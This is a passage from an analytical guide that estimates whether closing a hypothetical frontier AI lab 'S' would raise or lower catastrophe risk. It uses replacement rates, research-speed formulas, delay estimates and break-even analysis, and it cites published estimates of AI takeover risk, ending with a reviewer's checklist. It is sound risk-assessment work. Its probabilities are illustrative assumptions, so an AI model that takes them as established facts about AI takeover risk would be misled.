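S earned $60 billion a year. By the deadline, its former customers spend $48 billion of that with the other three labs and no longer spend the remaining $12 billion on AI. The rest of this assessment doesn't depend on how the $48 billion divides among the three labs, which the diversion ratios would show.

S employed 1,000 of the 4,000 researchers at the four labs. Half of S's researchers join rivals, which also hire everyone they would have hired otherwise, and the other half leave the field. The cloud companies that owned S's chips lease all of them to the other labs.

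F moves up from fourth place to third but is still six months behind, so the number of labs within three months of the best falls from three to two.

| Quantity | With S | After S closes | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending by S's customers | $60 billion | $48 billion | 80% |
| Researchers at frontier labs | 4,000 | 3,500 | 50% |
| Chips at frontier labs | All in use | All in use | 100% |
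| Labs within three months of the best | 3 | 2 | 0% |

A defender of S could truthfully say that rivals replaced all of its chips, and a critic could truthfully say that nobody replaced it as a close competitor.

The last row is the hardest to interpret. As an example of a merger that may substantially lessen competition, the CMA's *Merger assessment guidelines* (2021) give one that involves the market leader and reduces the number of significant competitors from four to three. But they set no threshold for the number of competitors, because the effect depends on the market. With AI labs, even the direction of the effect is unclear. A and B might relax with one fewer rival close behind, or race harder because each now has a better chance of winning. The example assumes that their competitive behaviour doesn't change.

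### From staff and chips to a delay

The next step needs a linking premise that turns researchers and chips into speed. The example uses a simple one:

speed of progress ∝ √(researchers × chips)

Under this rule, doubling both inputs doubles the speed, and doubling only one raises it by about 41%. S's closure leaves 87.5% of the researchers and all the chips, so speed falls to √(0.875 × 1) = 93.5% of what it was. If the first dangerous system was 24 months away, it is now 24 ÷ 0.935 = 25.7 months away, a delay of about 1.7 months.

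The 24 months are invented too, though some forecasts are similar. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The delay is proportional to the length of the path, so if the system were only 12 months away, S's exit would delay it by about 25 days.

The rule does not include revenue. The rivals' extra $48 billion a year could help them hire staff and buy chips, but the example already counts the staff and chips they gain from S by the deadline, so adding the revenue would count some of those resources twice. An assessor looking five years ahead would have to consider what else the money could buy.

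The square-root rule gives researchers and chips equal weight, but there are reasons to choose other weights. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give researchers a weight of 0.8 and computing 0.2, because American research and development organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay. Their formula fits several decades of papers, patents and test results reasonably well. But frontier labs spend far more on chips than ordinary research organisations, so 0.8 is probably too high for them.

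Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, weight each input by its share of a lab's research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a weight of about one third for researchers.

| Weight on researchers | Fall in speed | Delay, months |
|---|---|---|
| One third, from the estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite | 4.4% | 1.1 |
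| One half, the square-root rule | 6.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.8, from Douglas and Verstyuk | 10.1% | 2.7 |

The rule also makes an assumption about how easily chips can make up for missing researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on four AI labs from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 under the square-root rule, higher if the inputs replace each other more easily, and 0 if research needs them in fixed proportions. One version of their analysis gives 2.58. The other, which allows for experiments needing more compute as models grow, gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

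This disagreement makes little difference here unless the elasticity is near 0. With equal weights and an elasticity of 2.58, speed falls by 6.3% instead of 6.5%. With an elasticity near 0, if the labs had exactly enough researchers for their chips, losing an eighth of the researchers slows progress by an eighth and causes a delay of 3.4 months. If they had more researchers than their chips could keep busy, losing 500 might cause no delay.

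Two further effects would shorten the delay. First, labs that work separately often repeat each other's experiments, which economists call "stepping on toes". Tadepalli (2026) includes a term for this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If doubling total research effort raised the speed of progress by only 41%, S's exit would delay progress by 0.8 months. Second, as AI systems do more of the research, progress depends more on the chips that run them, and S's rivals now have all of those chips.

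The estimate of 1.7 months is too low if the 500 who left the field included S's most original researchers. The square-root rule counts researchers without weighing their ability, and Tadepalli, like the LessWrong user quoted earlier, doubts that any number of weaker researchers could replace someone like Alec Radford.

### From the delay to the risk

The example also needs each lab's chance of being first to build a dangerous system, and the chance that its system, once built, causes a catastrophe.

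| Lab | Chance of being first, with S | Chance of being first, without S | Chance that its system causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 30% | – | 10% |
| A | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| B | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| F | 0% | 10% | 30% |

F had practically no chance of winning against three labs that were months ahead, but it has a small chance now that S is gone and some of S's staff and chips are at F.

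If only the first dangerous system matters, the risk is the weighted average from the earlier three-lab example:

- with S, 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%;
- without S, 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%.

In this example, three of the four extra percentage points come from replacing S's system with one as dangerous as A's or B's, and both of those labs are ordinary competitors. The fourth comes from F, the least careful lab and the one a defender has in mind when saying that reckless developers would take S's place.

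If all four labs eventually build one and each system is a separate danger, the other formula from that example gives:

- with S, 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 59.7%;
- without S, 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 55.2%.

S's exit therefore raises the risk by 4 points on one count and lowers it by about 4.5 points on the other. Someone unsure which count is right can weight the two results by how likely each count is to be right. If delay is worth nothing, the exit raises the expected risk only if there is more than about a 53% chance that only the first system matters.

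Both calculations assume that S's exit doesn't change how dangerous A's and B's systems are. That is doubtful if A and B had been using S's safety research or copying its practices. In the second calculation, the exit would no longer lower the risk if it raised the chance of catastrophe from each of their systems from 20% to just over 24%. S's defenders might find it easier to show an increase of that size than to show that only the first system matters.

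### How much a month of delay has to be worth

So far the 1.7 months have not reduced the risk. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's argument that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems it brings. Nobody knows how much a month of delay is worth, but the assessor can work out how much it would have to be worth to change the verdict. This method is called break-even analysis. Sunstein (2014), in a Harvard discussion paper on the limits of quantification, describes its use in government regulation, where an agency that can't measure a rule's benefits asks how large they would have to be to justify the rule.

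If only the first system matters, the exit adds 4 percentage points of risk and gains 1.66 months, so

break-even value = 4 ÷ 1.66 = 2.4 percentage points a month.

S's exit lowers the risk only if each month of delay removes more than that. If researchers have a weight of one third, the delay is shorter and the break-even rises to 3.7 points a month. If their weight is 0.8, the break-even falls to 1.5. On the second count, the exit lowers the risk even without the delay.

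Is 2.4 points a month plausible? *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under a plan with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. The difference is 68 points over 120 months, or about 0.6 points a month. Part of that comes from the cooperation and effort, so the extra time alone is worth less on average. But the first few months of serious safety work could each be worth several times as much as a month in the ninth year.

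Gan's takeoff model gives a higher figure. He assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard by about 64%, or about 13% for 1.66 months. Applied to A, B and F, this lowers the risk after S's exit from 21% to 18.5%, or 1.5 points per month of delay. Even so, the exit would still raise the risk. With the 2.7-month delay from Douglas and Verstyuk's weights, the same assumption gives 17.1%, almost exactly the risk with S open. A critic who relies on the delay should therefore focus on showing that researchers are the scarce input.

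The critic also has to explain who would use the extra time. If S did a large part of the world's safety research and half its researchers have left the field, each extra month may produce less safety work than a month did before.

Delay could also leave people exposed to other threats for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligent AI could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as those from synthetic biology. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the best date for building such a system likewise depends on this background risk as well as on how fast safety improves. The effect is probably small here. A model in *Differential technological development* implies that getting advanced AI one year later would add 0.16 percentage points to other risks. At that rate, S's exit would add about 0.02 points, far too little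 to affect a comparison between 17% and 21%.

### Writing the verdict

"Closing S would make the world more dangerous" is a poor summary of these results, because it hides the assumption that decides the matter. "The effect is uncertain" is no better, since it gives the reader nothing to check. A conditional statement avoids both problems:

If S closes in January 2027, and within a year its rivals hire half its researchers and lease all its chips, the first dangerous system will arrive about 1.7 months later than if S had stayed open. If only that first system matters, the closure raises the risk of catastrophe from 17% to 21% before counting any benefit from the delay. Each month of delay would have to remove more than about 2.4 percentage points for the closure to lower the risk overall. If every lab's system is a separate danger, the closure lowers the risk from 59.7% to 55.2%, even if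 the delay itself doesn't reduce risk. Both results assume that A, B and F are as careful without S as with it.

The 80% replacement rate for revenue and F's rise to third place are missing because no step of the calculation used them.

Cunningham and colleagues state their main result in a similar form. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers, and find that it could if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9%, so their answer is "not yet", though they add that the figure has been rising. A reader with a better estimate can compare it with 15% without redoing the rest of the work, and can use the 2.4 points in the verdict on S in the same way.

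Naming the input that contributes most to the uncertainty also helps. Tadepalli, who studies the same problem as Cunningham and colleagues, finds a lasting acceleration in 49% of his simulations. He also calculates that learning how fast AI research is becoming more efficient in its use of computing would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs would resolve 24%. The 49% figure would be little help without this calculation, which shows readers which measurement to ask for.

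For S, the most important input is whether later systems matter, because the answer reverses the verdict. If only the first system matters, the next most important input is how careful S is. If S's system had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 10%, the risk with S open would be 18.5% and the break-even would fall from 2.4 points a month to 1.5. Estimating that 10% therefore deserves more of an assessor's time than surveying customers.

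### A reviewer's checklist

1. Has the author said what happens to the lab, when, and what the alternative is?
2. Does every replacement rate have a named quantity, a unit and a deadline?
3. Has the author treated a refilled rank or share as evidence that an amount stayed the same?
4. Is there a stated premise, with evidence, wherever the argument moves from one quantity to another?
5. Has the author counted anything twice, such as revenue and the chips it pays for?
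6. Has the author applied the same test to the lab's safety work as to its capability work?
7. What is the risk if only the first dangerous system matters, and what is it if every system does?
8. How much would a month of delay have to be worth to reverse the verdict?
9. Which single input would change the verdict most, and how good is the evidence for it?
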